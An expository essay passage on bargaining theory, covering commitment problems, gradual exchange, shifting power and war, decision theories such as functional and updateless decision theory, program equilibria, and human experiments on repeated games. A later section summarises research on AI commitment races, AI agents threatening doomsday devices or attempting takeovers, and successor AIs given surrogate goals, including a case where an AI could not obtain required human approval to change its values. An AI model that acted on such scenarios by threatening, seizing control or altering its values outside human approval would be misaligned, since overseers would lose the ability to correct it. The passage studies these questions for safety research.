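The standoff between North and South would be the same for an oilfield a thousand times as valuable, because delay reduces each side's potential gains by a percentage. That changes if one side knows something about its own gains that the other doesn't. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Pei and Vairo (2023) added a seller whose production cost may be high or low, and the buyer can't observe which. The buyer may then make a low offer that only a low-cost seller would accept, risking a long delay with a high-cost one. This happens only if the two costs are far enough apart and a low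 cost is likely enough.

A large prize may also make commitments less reliable, since the $5,000 forfeit that holds a buyer to his limit on a small house won't hold him to it on a mansion. In the table above, a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut the chance of impasse from 64% to 25%. But troops with no line of retreat are committed whatever the prize is worth.

Fear of impasse is the restraint most likely to grow as the stakes rise, because a fight over a decisive prize may do far more damage than the prize is worth. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tension in diplomacy, where larger demands carry a greater risk of war. In a bargaining model by Rasmusen, the side with the larger share has less reason to be tough, because it would lose more if bargaining broke down.

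Suppose each side loses L in an impasse, rather than getting nothing, and the prize is worth S. If an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q = 0.8 and has a negligible cost, a side whose opponent is certain to try gains by trying too only if L is less than S/8. When L is larger and neither side knows what the other will do, each tries only some of the time, and the chance of impasse is (S/(S + 2L))². This chance is 11% if the loss equals the prize and 0.2% if the loss is ten times the prize. If the prize grows while the loss stays fixed, the chance rises back to 64%, which it reaches when the prize is eight times the loss.

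No matter how large L is, it doesn't deter a side from committing if its opponent will stay uncommitted. With q = 0.8, that side can expect 90% of the prize by committing to demand all of it, compared with 50% by staying uncommitted. A worse impasse gives the opponent a stronger reason to yield, which makes both sides more eager to commit first.

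## Splitting one large stake into many small ones

The parties can sometimes divide a large stake into smaller ones. In his essay on bargaining, Schelling imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Both know that if one pays first, the other may keep his million, so perhaps neither pays. Schelling advised dividing the million into many small contributions. Each party then risks only one contribution at a time, and each has a reason to continue, because if he stops, the other will too. Economists call this gradualism.

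### Instalments and the restraint condition

Two sides agree to exchange goods. Each gives up goods worth 100 to itself and 150 to the other, so each gains 50 if both deliver. A side that accepts the other's goods and keeps its own gains a further 100. Their later dealings are those of the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95, so a side that cheats loses a total of 9.5 in future gains. If they exchange everything at once, the stake of 100 far exceeds this loss, and both cheat.

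If they exchange in 20 steps of 5, cheating in any step gains only 5, so both deliver to the end. They don't even need 20 steps. A side that cheats early also loses its gains from the steps still to come, so the early steps can be larger than the last one:

| Step | Largest safe size | Total from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Second-last | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| Third-last | 20.4 | 44.0 |
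| Fourth-last | 29.6 | 73.6 |
| Fifth-last | 42.7 | 116.2 |

Five steps are therefore enough for a stake of 100.

Every number in the table depends on the 9.5 that a cheat loses after the exchange is over. If the two sides will have no later dealings, a known last instalment is itself a final encounter. Nothing deters cheating on it, so by backward induction the whole exchange fails, even if the 100 is split into a thousand pieces.

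Very little future value is enough to prevent this, though. If a cheat would lose only 0.1 in value after the exchange, instead of 9.5, the two sides can still exchange the whole 100 in 17 steps. A deposit that both sides forfeit if either cheats, like the joint bank account in Benoît and Krishna's example, would also work.

### Instalments with no last one

Another solution is to continue the exchange indefinitely in ever smaller steps. Each side hands over 29.8 in the first step and then about 70% of the previous amount in each later step (20.9, 14.7, 10.3 and so on). The total approaches 100, but there is no last step. At every point the gain from cheating equals the discounted gains from all the later steps, so neither side does better by cheating. The delay reduces each side's gain by about a tenth compared with an honest exchange on the first day.

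In 2004, the economists Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder applied this idea to a seller who has to invest before the buyer pays. Once the seller has invested, the buyer has no reason to repay the investment, so in a single transaction the seller invests nothing. In their solution, the seller makes a series of ever-smaller investments, and the buyer repays each one because the seller would otherwise stop. As the frictions in their model shrink to zero, the outcome approaches the best possible one.

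The solution works only if the parties can divide the goods without limit. If nobody can hand over less than 1, the sequence above can't continue beyond the tenth step, and both sides know it.

Some projects are worth nothing until the last instalment is made. Anat Admati and Motty Perry modelled one in 1991, in which two partners take turns to contribute and can't get their contributions back. If the finished project is worth 100 to each of them and the discount factor is 0.95, either will contribute up to 5 to finish it today, because waiting a round for the other to finish it would reduce its value to him by 5. Each will also contribute something to bring the project within 5 of completion, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. But the partners leave some worthwhile projects unbuilt. In a simple version, where contributing an amount costs exactly that amount, they never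 build anything that costs more than 100, although it would be worth 200 to them together.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, considered two players who each choose a level of cooperation and can never lower it. This fits concessions that nobody can take back, such as revealing a secret. A player can cheat only by refusing to go further, and the other can punish this only by stopping too. If both follow the same path, the best they can do is raise their levels gradually. Lockwood and Thomas found that when payoffs change smoothly, the players always stop short of the level that would be best for both, however patient they are.

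To see why, imagine that each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 1 per round. The first unit raises the other player's payoff by 2 per round, and this benefit falls steadily to 1 for the hundredth unit. Both would do best at 100 units each. But a player who adds a unit starts losing 1 per round immediately, and the other player matches it only a round later. With a discount factor of 0.95, adding a unit is therefore worthwhile only while 0.95 times the benefit is more than 1, so their efforts level off at about 95 units each. With a discount factor of 0.99 they level off at about 99, which agrees with the finding in the 1999 working-paper version that very patient players come close to the ideal payoff without reaching it.

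### Starting small with a stranger

Small first steps also help a party that doesn't know whom it is dealing with. In papers from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson studied partners who are each unsure whether the other wants to cooperate. Partners who do want to can reach full cooperation, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start with low enough stakes and raise them over time.

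The stakes must not rise too fast. Consider an opportunist who gets nothing from honest dealings and can cheat once, taking whatever is at stake at the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, he will wait if the stakes grow by more than about 5% a round. If they grow more slowly, he cheats in the first round, when his partner loses little. At the threshold rate, the stake takes about 90 rounds to grow from 1 to 100.

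This test fails when a decisive encounter is coming. If the opportunist starts with a stake of 1 and knows that a prize of 10,000 will arrive within the next 179 rounds, he does better to behave honestly until then. His partner therefore can't learn anything from his good conduct over small stakes about what he will do with the large one.

### When each instalment shifts the balance of power

One instalment leaves neither side in the exchange weaker than before. Land and weapons are different, because whoever gains some of them is better placed to demand the rest. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) mentions the disputes over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

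Fearon (1996) modeled this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each round, one state proposes a division of territory and its rival either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory for good, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the round before. Fearon found that the rival never fights, even though each concession leaves it weaker when the next demand comes, provided that the states can divide territory as finely as they like and the odds of winning change smoothly with the territory held. The proposer demands just enough to leave its rival indifferent between fighting and giving way. Fearon compares this to what Schelling called salami tactics, because no single demand is worth a war.

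Suppose the whole territory yields 1 per round, a war costs the rival 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the two sides start with an even split. If territory did not affect the odds of winning a war, the proposer would demand 5 percentage points more at once and then stop. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the rival resists harder, because a loss now weakens it later, and the proposer can demand only a quarter of a point. But it can demand another quarter of a point every round, so the rival has nothing left after 200 rounds.

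The outcome depends on how strongly the odds respond to territory. Fearon's equations give these results for three cases:

| Rise in the chance of winning for each extra point of territory | Proposer starts with 50% | Proposer starts with 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Proposer ends with 60% | Proposer ends with 60% |
| 1 point | Rival disappears after 200 rounds | Rival disappears after 260 rounds |
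| 1.5 points | Rival disappears after about 90 rounds | Proposer shrinks to 5% |

In the top row, a side that gives up land loses strength more slowly than it loses land, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains, and the concessions stop. In the bottom row, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. The proposer keeps its last 5% only because its rival won't go to war over so little.

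Fearon shows that the pattern in the top row holds under almost any bargaining procedure that lets both sides fight in any round, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction. The same is true of the bottom row if one side starts clearly ahead. The pattern in the middle row depends entirely on who makes the offers.

Dividing the stake therefore prevents war in this model, but the weaker side may still lose as much through a long series of small concessions as it would have lost in one decisive defeat. It does benefit from the shrinking remainder in the meantime.

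### Lumpy transfers

Peace is less secure if a small transfer of territory can abruptly change the odds of winning a war. Suppose a river divides the territory equally between two states. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war and would rather fight than accept half. Any foothold across the river would raise its chance to 70%. With the same war costs and discount factor as before, the weaker state gets 0.35 per round from fighting now and about 0.26 from conceding a sliver of land and facing the stronger state's new demands, so it fights.

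Both states would prefer a deal in which the stronger one took a little land across the river and demanded nothing more. But the weaker state knows that the stronger one would then have every reason to use its new position to demand more. Fearon finds the same problem when land comes in indivisible blocks. Sufficiently patient states will go to war if one of them is dissatisfied with the present division, however small the blocks are.

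In the river example, even a jump from 60% to 61% would start a war, which seems too small a change to have that effect. Powell traces such results to Fearon's assumption that a war has a fixed cost, which hardly matters to a patient state weighing it against an endless stream of benefits. He instead assumes that a war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits. If that fraction is a fifth and the satisfied state makes the offers, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war between patient states. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a small jump can still be enough.

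### The same shift in one step and in ten

Powell argues that sudden shifts in power cause war in the same way whether they come from a transfer of land or from something else, such as one economy growing faster than another. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each state could secure by fighting in round t, B the total value of all present and future benefits, and d the discount factor. War is certain at some point if, on every peaceful path, there is a round in which

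d·M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

or in which the same holds with the states reversed. The left side measures the shift in power towards the first state. The right side is the surplus that the two save by not fighting. When the shift is larger than the surplus, the rising state can't credibly promise its rival enough to make peace worthwhile, because it will be strong enough to take the promised share back.

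Suppose two states divide benefits of 1 per round, which at a discount factor of 0.95 are worth 20 in total. A war destroys a fifth of the benefits. The rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%, and the declining state makes the offers. The declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 from fighting now. Once the shift is complete, the rising state could expect 11.2 from fighting, so it will accept nothing less.

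| | Shift in one round | Shift spread over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power in the first round | 5.84 | 0.37 |
| Surplus from not fighting | 4 | 4 |
| Declining state's payoff from fighting now | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Most it can get from peace | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Result | War | Peace |

When the shift takes ten rounds, the declining state can keep all the benefits in the meantime. The rising state accepts this because it values what it will get later more than a war today. Peace depends on the benefits collected between the steps, so taking all ten steps in a single afternoon would be no better than taking one large step.

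Who makes the offers also matters. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell considers a rising state that makes all of them. Such a state will keep the whole surplus in every later round, so it can't credibly promise to share it. With the numbers above, the states would then need to spread the shift over 14 rounds, rather than ten, to prevent a war.

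Some shifts in power don't come from the stake, so dividing it can't slow them. For example, a state that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival a chance to strike first. By Powell's condition, if a war destroys a fifth of the benefits and striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, sufficiently patient states have no peaceful division that both prefer to attacking.

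In the later chapter, Powell concedes that a shift larger than the whole surplus may seem implausible, since a state that sees its power declining can spend more on arms. The best statistical support he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to make their policies hard to change. A few seats can transfer a great deal of power there, but only because an established institution gives the majority its privileges. He considers this evidence of limited relevance to places with weak institutions. He also cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly selected civil wars, in which changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the war.

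### Bargaining over the cause of the shift

A rising state that can foresee a preventive war has a reason to limit its own rise. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed that, in its basic model, even a large shift in power never leads to war if the two states can bargain over weapons and other sources of strength as well as over territory. In the one-round example above, the rising state could give up enough weapons to hold its later chance of winning to 57%. Waiting would then be worth slightly more to the declining state than the 11.2 it expects from fighting. The rising state would get about 8.7, compared with 4.8 from a war.

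Chadefaux gives several historical cases. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1772, Austria accepted Russia's gains against Turkey after being compensated with part of a third country, Poland.

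He suggests that many more cases leave no record because states avoid building weapons that would alarm their rivals. That may well be true, but the lack of a record makes the argument hard to test. His basic model also lasts only two rounds, so a state that gives up weapons in the first has no time to rebuild them and use its regained strength later. Over a longer period, the two sides would have to keep renewing the bargain.

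Chadefaux himself describes several ways it can fail. A rising state that cares much less about the future than its rival won't make large concessions today to preserve benefits tomorrow. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others, and in his three-state model this can make war the better choice. Domestic opposition may also be an obstacle. Many Japanese right-wing politicians and the army saw the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and someone tried to assassinate Hamaguchi, the prime minister who signed it, that year. Even a leader who means to keep an agreement can't bind a successor.

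### What makes a stake hard to divide

Some stakes lose their value when the parties divide them. A government may gain nothing from holding part of a sacred site, and there is no useful fraction of a first nuclear weapon. Powell points out that even then, a lottery would be better for both rivals than a war. If one side has a 60% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 48% of the prize to that side and 32% to the other. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 60% and 40%. But the loser of the lottery would still have an army and might fight anyway.

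Instalments also work only if each side can check one before handing over the next. In the exchange with 20 steps of 5, suppose neither side can tell whether the goods are genuine until a round later. A side that sends worthless goods in the last two steps gains nearly 10 and loses only about 9 in its later dealings, so it cheats. Longer delays in checking increase the incentive to cheat, which is a particular problem for things that are easy to hide, such as stocks of weapons or progress in software.

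The hardest problem arises when the first gain makes the rest easy to take. If the first 20 units out of 100 give their owner the power to seize the other 80, the first instalment puts all 100 at stake. The parties could divide those 20 more finely, but if the power comes all at once with the twentieth unit, handing over that unit still lets the recipient seize the other 80.

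## Choosing a policy in advance when no one will punish the act

If the twentieth unit of territory lets its owner seize the other 80, a state can safely hand it over only to someone who will keep an unenforceable promise not to seize the rest. Once the recipient has the unit, he would gain by breaking that promise, and no later encounter is worth enough to deter him. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that he may still have good reason to keep the promise, because people who would break it tend not to receive the unit.

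### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier made an argument of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever benefits him most at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate with her, as long as she gains from it. She treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their character imperfectly but better than by guessing.

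Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 90% of the time, and everyone plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5 each for mutual loyalty, 1 each for mutual betrayal, and 6 for a lone betrayer whose victim gets 0). Constrained maximisers do better on average than straightforward maximisers if the latter fool them less than 60% of the time. If only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximiser, that limit falls to about 3.5%, because constrained maximisers meet each other so rarely that being fooled even occasionally outweighs what they gain from cooperating.

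A large stake weakens this restraint too. If a lone betrayer gets 1,001 instead of 6, and half the population are again constrained maximisers, the limit falls from 60% to 0.36%. The prize has to be small compared with how reliably others can spot a betrayer beforehand, whereas in a repeated game it has to be small compared with later losses.

### Whether the act itself is rational

Suppose the constrained maximiser has already received what she wanted, and it is her turn to keep her side of the bargain. It may have been good for her to be someone who keeps bargains, but it doesn't obviously follow that she should now keep this one.

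Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You'll get the money in the morning, and you can then change your mind. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking can only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and that they need a reason to do the thing itself.

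Derek Parfit thought that it could be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined two people on a desert island who can each see the other's dispositions. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to force the other to work for him. The other can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. But if the first man then makes a threat by mistake, the second will ignore it and both will die.

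Gauthier at first held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and in 1984 he applied this even to nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed. Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, he proposed a narrower test, under which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

Keeping a promise usually leaves a person better off than if she had never made it. Someone who was rescued because she promised to pay is better off, even after paying, than if she had promised nothing and nobody had helped her. But if a threat fails and carrying it out harms the person who made it, she would have done better not to make it. Someone who makes many threats might still benefit overall after carrying out a few, but only if her threats work in later encounters.

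The test also seems to count against resisting threats. Suppose someone has resolved to refuse an unfair demand and receives it anyway. If refusing would now leave her worse off than giving in, she would have done better without the resolution, so by Gauthier's test she should drop it. His revised view therefore supports keeping one's word in a last encounter, but is little help to a state facing a decisive ultimatum.

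### Acting as a predictor expects

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) lists Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of its theory, which does support some costly refusals. Causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts of rational choice, recommends the act with the best effects. In functional decision theory, an agent instead asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given everything that depends on that output. If someone has modelled her procedure accurately, a different output would also have meant a different prediction, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to a sum.

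A case from Parfit illustrates the value of choosing a policy in advance. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. A traveller who follows causal decision theory would see no point in paying once she was safe. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. A traveller who follows functional decision theory would pay. With these figures, her expected loss is about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for the traveller who follows causal decision theory.

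In this example, the driver could be much worse at detecting lies and the traveller should still be the kind of person who pays. Let G be what an agent gains if the other side trusts her and she breaks her promise, let C be what keeping it would cost her, and let a be the chance that the other side predicts her correctly. Keeping promises is the better policy if

a > G / (2G − C).

| Cost of keeping the promise, as a share of G | Accuracy needed |
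|---|---|
| 0.1% (the traveller) | 50.03% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% |

The third row shows the recipient of the twentieth unit. If the other side trusts him, he gets 100 by seizing everything or 20 by keeping his word. The prediction has to be closer to perfect as the prize becomes more decisive.

### Refusing an ultimatum

Suppose a rival can demand either 5 or 9 units out of 10. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. There will be no further dealings, and nobody is watching. A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts a demand for 9 and gets 1.

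A responder who follows functional decision theory considers how her rule affects the demand. Let s be the chance that the rival foresees her rule and adjusts to it, asking for 5 if she would refuse anything higher. Otherwise, he demands 9 regardless of her rule. A policy of refusing demands above 5 then earns her 5 × s on average, and a policy of accepting earns her 1, so refusing is better if s is above 20%. If the rival never adjusts to her rule, refusing leaves her with 0 instead of 1.

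If refusal also starts a war in which she loses 10, s has to be above 73%, and if she would lose 100, it has to be above 96%. The more destructive the war would be, the surer she must be that the other side has understood her.

Yudkowsky has suggested a softer rule of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If the responder accepts a demand for 9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, the rival expects slightly less than 5 and would do better to ask for half. She still gets something from rivals who can't or won't adjust, which lowers the threshold for s from 20% to about 10%. If a breakdown would cost each side 10, she needs to refuse only about 21% of the time, and the threshold falls from 73% to about 37%.

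By the time the responder hears the demand for 9, the prediction has already failed, and her refusal can't change it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai outlined in 2009, addresses this objection by having the agent choose a complete rule based on what she believed before she observed anything, and then follow it in whatever situation arises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for an agent to bind herself to an act, it is also rational for her to act predictably as though she had. Such an agent doesn't have to foresee each dilemma or pay for a commitment device.

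Backward induction reflects a different idea of planning, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. The planner works out what she will want to do later and adopts only plans that she will then want to follow, so she can't make the promises that would help her most. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by the AI researcher Martín Soto, points out that such a planner is perfectly consistent, because she never abandons a plan.

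Part of this dispute may be about words. Parfit asks whether an act is rational, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask which procedure gets an agent more of what she wants. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in these theories to this kind of disagreement about what decision theory is for.

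The theory also requires agents to reason from mathematical falsehoods. If a procedure outputs "accept", supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why they need the falsehood, since an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is an ordinary possibility.

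### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could predict each other exactly. Each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the program that makes cooperation possible. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

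With the payoffs used above, two players who both submit this program get 5 each. If one of them submits any other program, the code will not match, so the other player's program will defect and the player who switched will get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium even though the players will never meet again.

Unlike cooperation based on reputation, the two programs would remain an equilibrium if the payoff for a lone betrayer rose from 6 to 1,001, because neither will cooperate with a program that betrays it. The stake matters only if a player can cheat on the code itself, for example by showing one program and running another. At that payoff, a 0.4% chance of getting away with it makes cheating worth trying.

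The original program is also fragile, because it defects against a program that would make all the same choices but contains one extra space. Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the other program would do. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so players who can read each other's code still have to coordinate on a good outcome. As in the folk theorem for repeated games, many divisions of a prize can be stable.

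DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information. In their example, one country doesn't know whether another's army is weak or strong. The second country could let inspectors in, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country keeps them out, and the uncertainty may lead to war.

Suppose the second country's army is strong, giving it a 60% chance of winning a territory worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The second country can expect 0.5 from fighting, and its rival can expect 0.3. If the rival thinks the army is probably weak, it may offer only 0.1, and the second country will fight. Both would prefer a division that gives the second country 0.6 and the rival 0.4, but the second country can't prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

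A conditional program can admit the inspectors only if the other side's program will accept the agreed division and not exploit the weak point. Against any other program, it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could expect if the others punished it. They present this as an upper limit on what highly transparent agents might achieve, and note that current systems lack these abilities.

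### When two policies meet

A policy of refusing unfair demands works well against a rival who adjusts to it, but a rival may instead have a policy of its own. Kokotajlo's two AGIs both follow policies they adopted for protection, and they go to war because they define fairness differently.

Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to avoid commitment races, which he thinks happen only if someone is foolish enough to reward a rival for committing first. An agent who refuses unfair demands often enough gives the rival no such reward, however early the rival commits. In a reply to Soto, he adds that a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant for strategic reasons, because she can learn anything and still respond as her earlier self would have wanted.

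In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but he worries about which information they should allow to change their actions. In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever she learns that the other won't is safe from a crash, but everyone can exploit her. Ignoring that information would make her harder to exploit but more likely to crash. Soto argues that no rule settles which policy is better without relying on the agent's initial beliefs. Two agents with different beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash, even if each chose well given its own beliefs.

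He also doubts that greater intelligence will fix this. A more capable system gets better at beating a human at Go, because the human stays the same, but not at beating a copy of itself. Similarly, agents that get better at reaching fair agreements may also get better at tricking each other to gain slightly more than their share.

Even Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has doubts. He says he has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky's rule for ultimatums works for one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn it into a general theory. He thinks everyone may just try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading. He also points out that people often give in to threats, so AI systems that learn from them might learn to do the same.

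The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a way to limit the damage when two sides make incompatible commitments. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Each side commits to a share of a pie without seeing the other's choice. If the shares add up to more than the whole pie, each side cuts the other's share down to the amount its own demand left over. It then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%.

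This rule destroys three times the overlap between the two demands. Two demands for 51% overlap by 2 points and destroy 6% of the pie, two demands for 60% destroy 60% of it, and two demands for 67% destroy all of it. So the scheme helps only if the two sides already have similar ideas of a fair share. The post's author later reported a potentially fatal flaw. A player might do better by adding an exception for opponents who had committed to an extreme demand before they knew about the exception. If enough players did that, committing blindly to extreme demands would become advantageous again.

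### A policy as a move in the race

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to model the stage at which agents choose their policies. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who will bargain over a resource. Their bargaining begins at time T, when each first knows exactly which program the other has committed to. Each program then outputs its demands and what it will do if the two sides' demands are incompatible.

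At any moment before T, each agent can commit to some limits on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing new abilities. The commitments can be partial. Alice might promise never to accept less than 50%, or hand the decision to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and settle the details later.

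Closing the channel is Schelling's tactic of being out of reach. Alice might use it if she wants a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will use it, because Bob has less reason to lock in a high demand in the meantime. The tactic carries the same risk of an impasse, since Bob can use it on her too.

In this model, resolving to follow updateless decision theory is a commitment like any other. An agent has to adopt the policy at some point, and the other agent may have already committed to something incompatible before learning of it. The agents may not reach an equilibrium, because their beliefs about each other before T may be wrong.

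DiGiovanni notes that the model includes only two agents and so doesn't explicitly account for reputational incentives. It therefore suits an isolated decisive encounter, but it can't show how large the stakes must be before reputation with other observers stops mattering. The model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information.

Flexibility doesn't necessarily solve the timing problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification is slow, both may commit before either learns of the other's demand, as in Schelling's example of letters that cross in the mail. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clash, but that promise would give its rival a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional demand.

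### Making the clash less costly

If clashes may happen anyway, agents can also agree in advance on a less destructive way to settle them, even if they disagree about what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off than their original strategies would have, whatever those strategies were.

One version is to honour the result of a simulated war. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if their demands clash, they simulate the war instead of fighting it, and the winner gets what it would have won in a real war. Like Powell's lottery, this keeps each side's odds of winning and avoids the destruction. But as with the lottery, the loser may fight anyway unless both AIs can bind themselves to accept the result.

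The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related scheme in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50% of the influence whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can submit a renegotiation program, which makes the original demand but adds a clause that applies only if the other side has also submitted such a program. If the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they take effect, and both sides avoid the worst outcome without lowering their demands.

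This is easiest to defend if the demands stay the same. But agents who know they will lose little in a clash have less reason to avoid one. In the earlier commitment model with q = 0.8, suppose the loss from an impasse falls from ten times the prize's value to the prize's value. Impasses become so much more common that each side's average loss from them rises from about 2% of the prize to 11%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a condition called participation independence, which requires each agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other had refused to take part in the scheme. An agent that accepts the scheme then faces no harsher bargaining than one that stays out. In the earlier work this proposal builds on, each side has to verify how the other's program would have behaved in a situation that never occurs, which may be hard. The two sides may also favour different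 improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem.

Surrogate goals might make some of this checking unnecessary. An AI could give its successor an additional goal that the AI doesn't care about, such as preventing the destruction of some worthless object. The successor would give in to threats against the object just as often as to threats against its original goals. If the object is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will target it instead, and carrying out the threat will do much less harm. The threatener loses no bargaining power, and the target has to concede no more than before.

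The order of decisions matters too. An AI that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may demand too much, because threats will no longer hurt it once it has the goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that early decisions could accidentally rule these schemes out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against other dangers. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would have no permitted way to adopt a surrogate goal.

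## Experiments with people on horizons and stakes

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the chance of another encounter exactly, for example by rolling a die after each round. Economists have used such methods since the 1970s to test whether people cooperate for the sake of later rounds, usually with anonymous volunteers who play the prisoner's dilemma for small sums. Researchers have also studied how people behave when large sums are at stake, in villages in India and Bangladesh and on television, but mostly in one-time encounters.

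### The chance of another round

Roth and Murnighan (1978) introduced random endings in an experiment with 121 players. When the chance of another round was 10.5%, 19% of players cooperated in the first round. That rose to 30% when the chance was 50%, and to 36% when it was 89.5%. Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tried twelve sets of payoffs with 252 players. First-round cooperation no longer rose steadily, and was 18%, 37% and 29% at the same three probabilities.

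Both experiments had weaknesses. The players faced an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy, and their pay wasn't proportional to the points they earned. They also played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, so they had little chance to learn.

The lack of practice turned out to matter a great deal. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants who played many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. They then estimated how often such people would have cooperated in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

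| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's players | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for the first repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People hardly respond to the chance of another round when they first play, but respond strongly once they have practised. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner after a game that happened to last 15 rounds than after one that lasted five, although the chance of continuing hadn't changed. People who face a decisive encounter will probably never have practised one, so the estimates for the first game may better predict what they would do.

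People also differ in how much they respond to the chance of another round. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, volunteers played against robots, and those who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection responded more strongly to the actual chance. The choices of those who scored poorly depended more on how patient they said they were, which should have made no difference.

### Random and fixed endings of the same length

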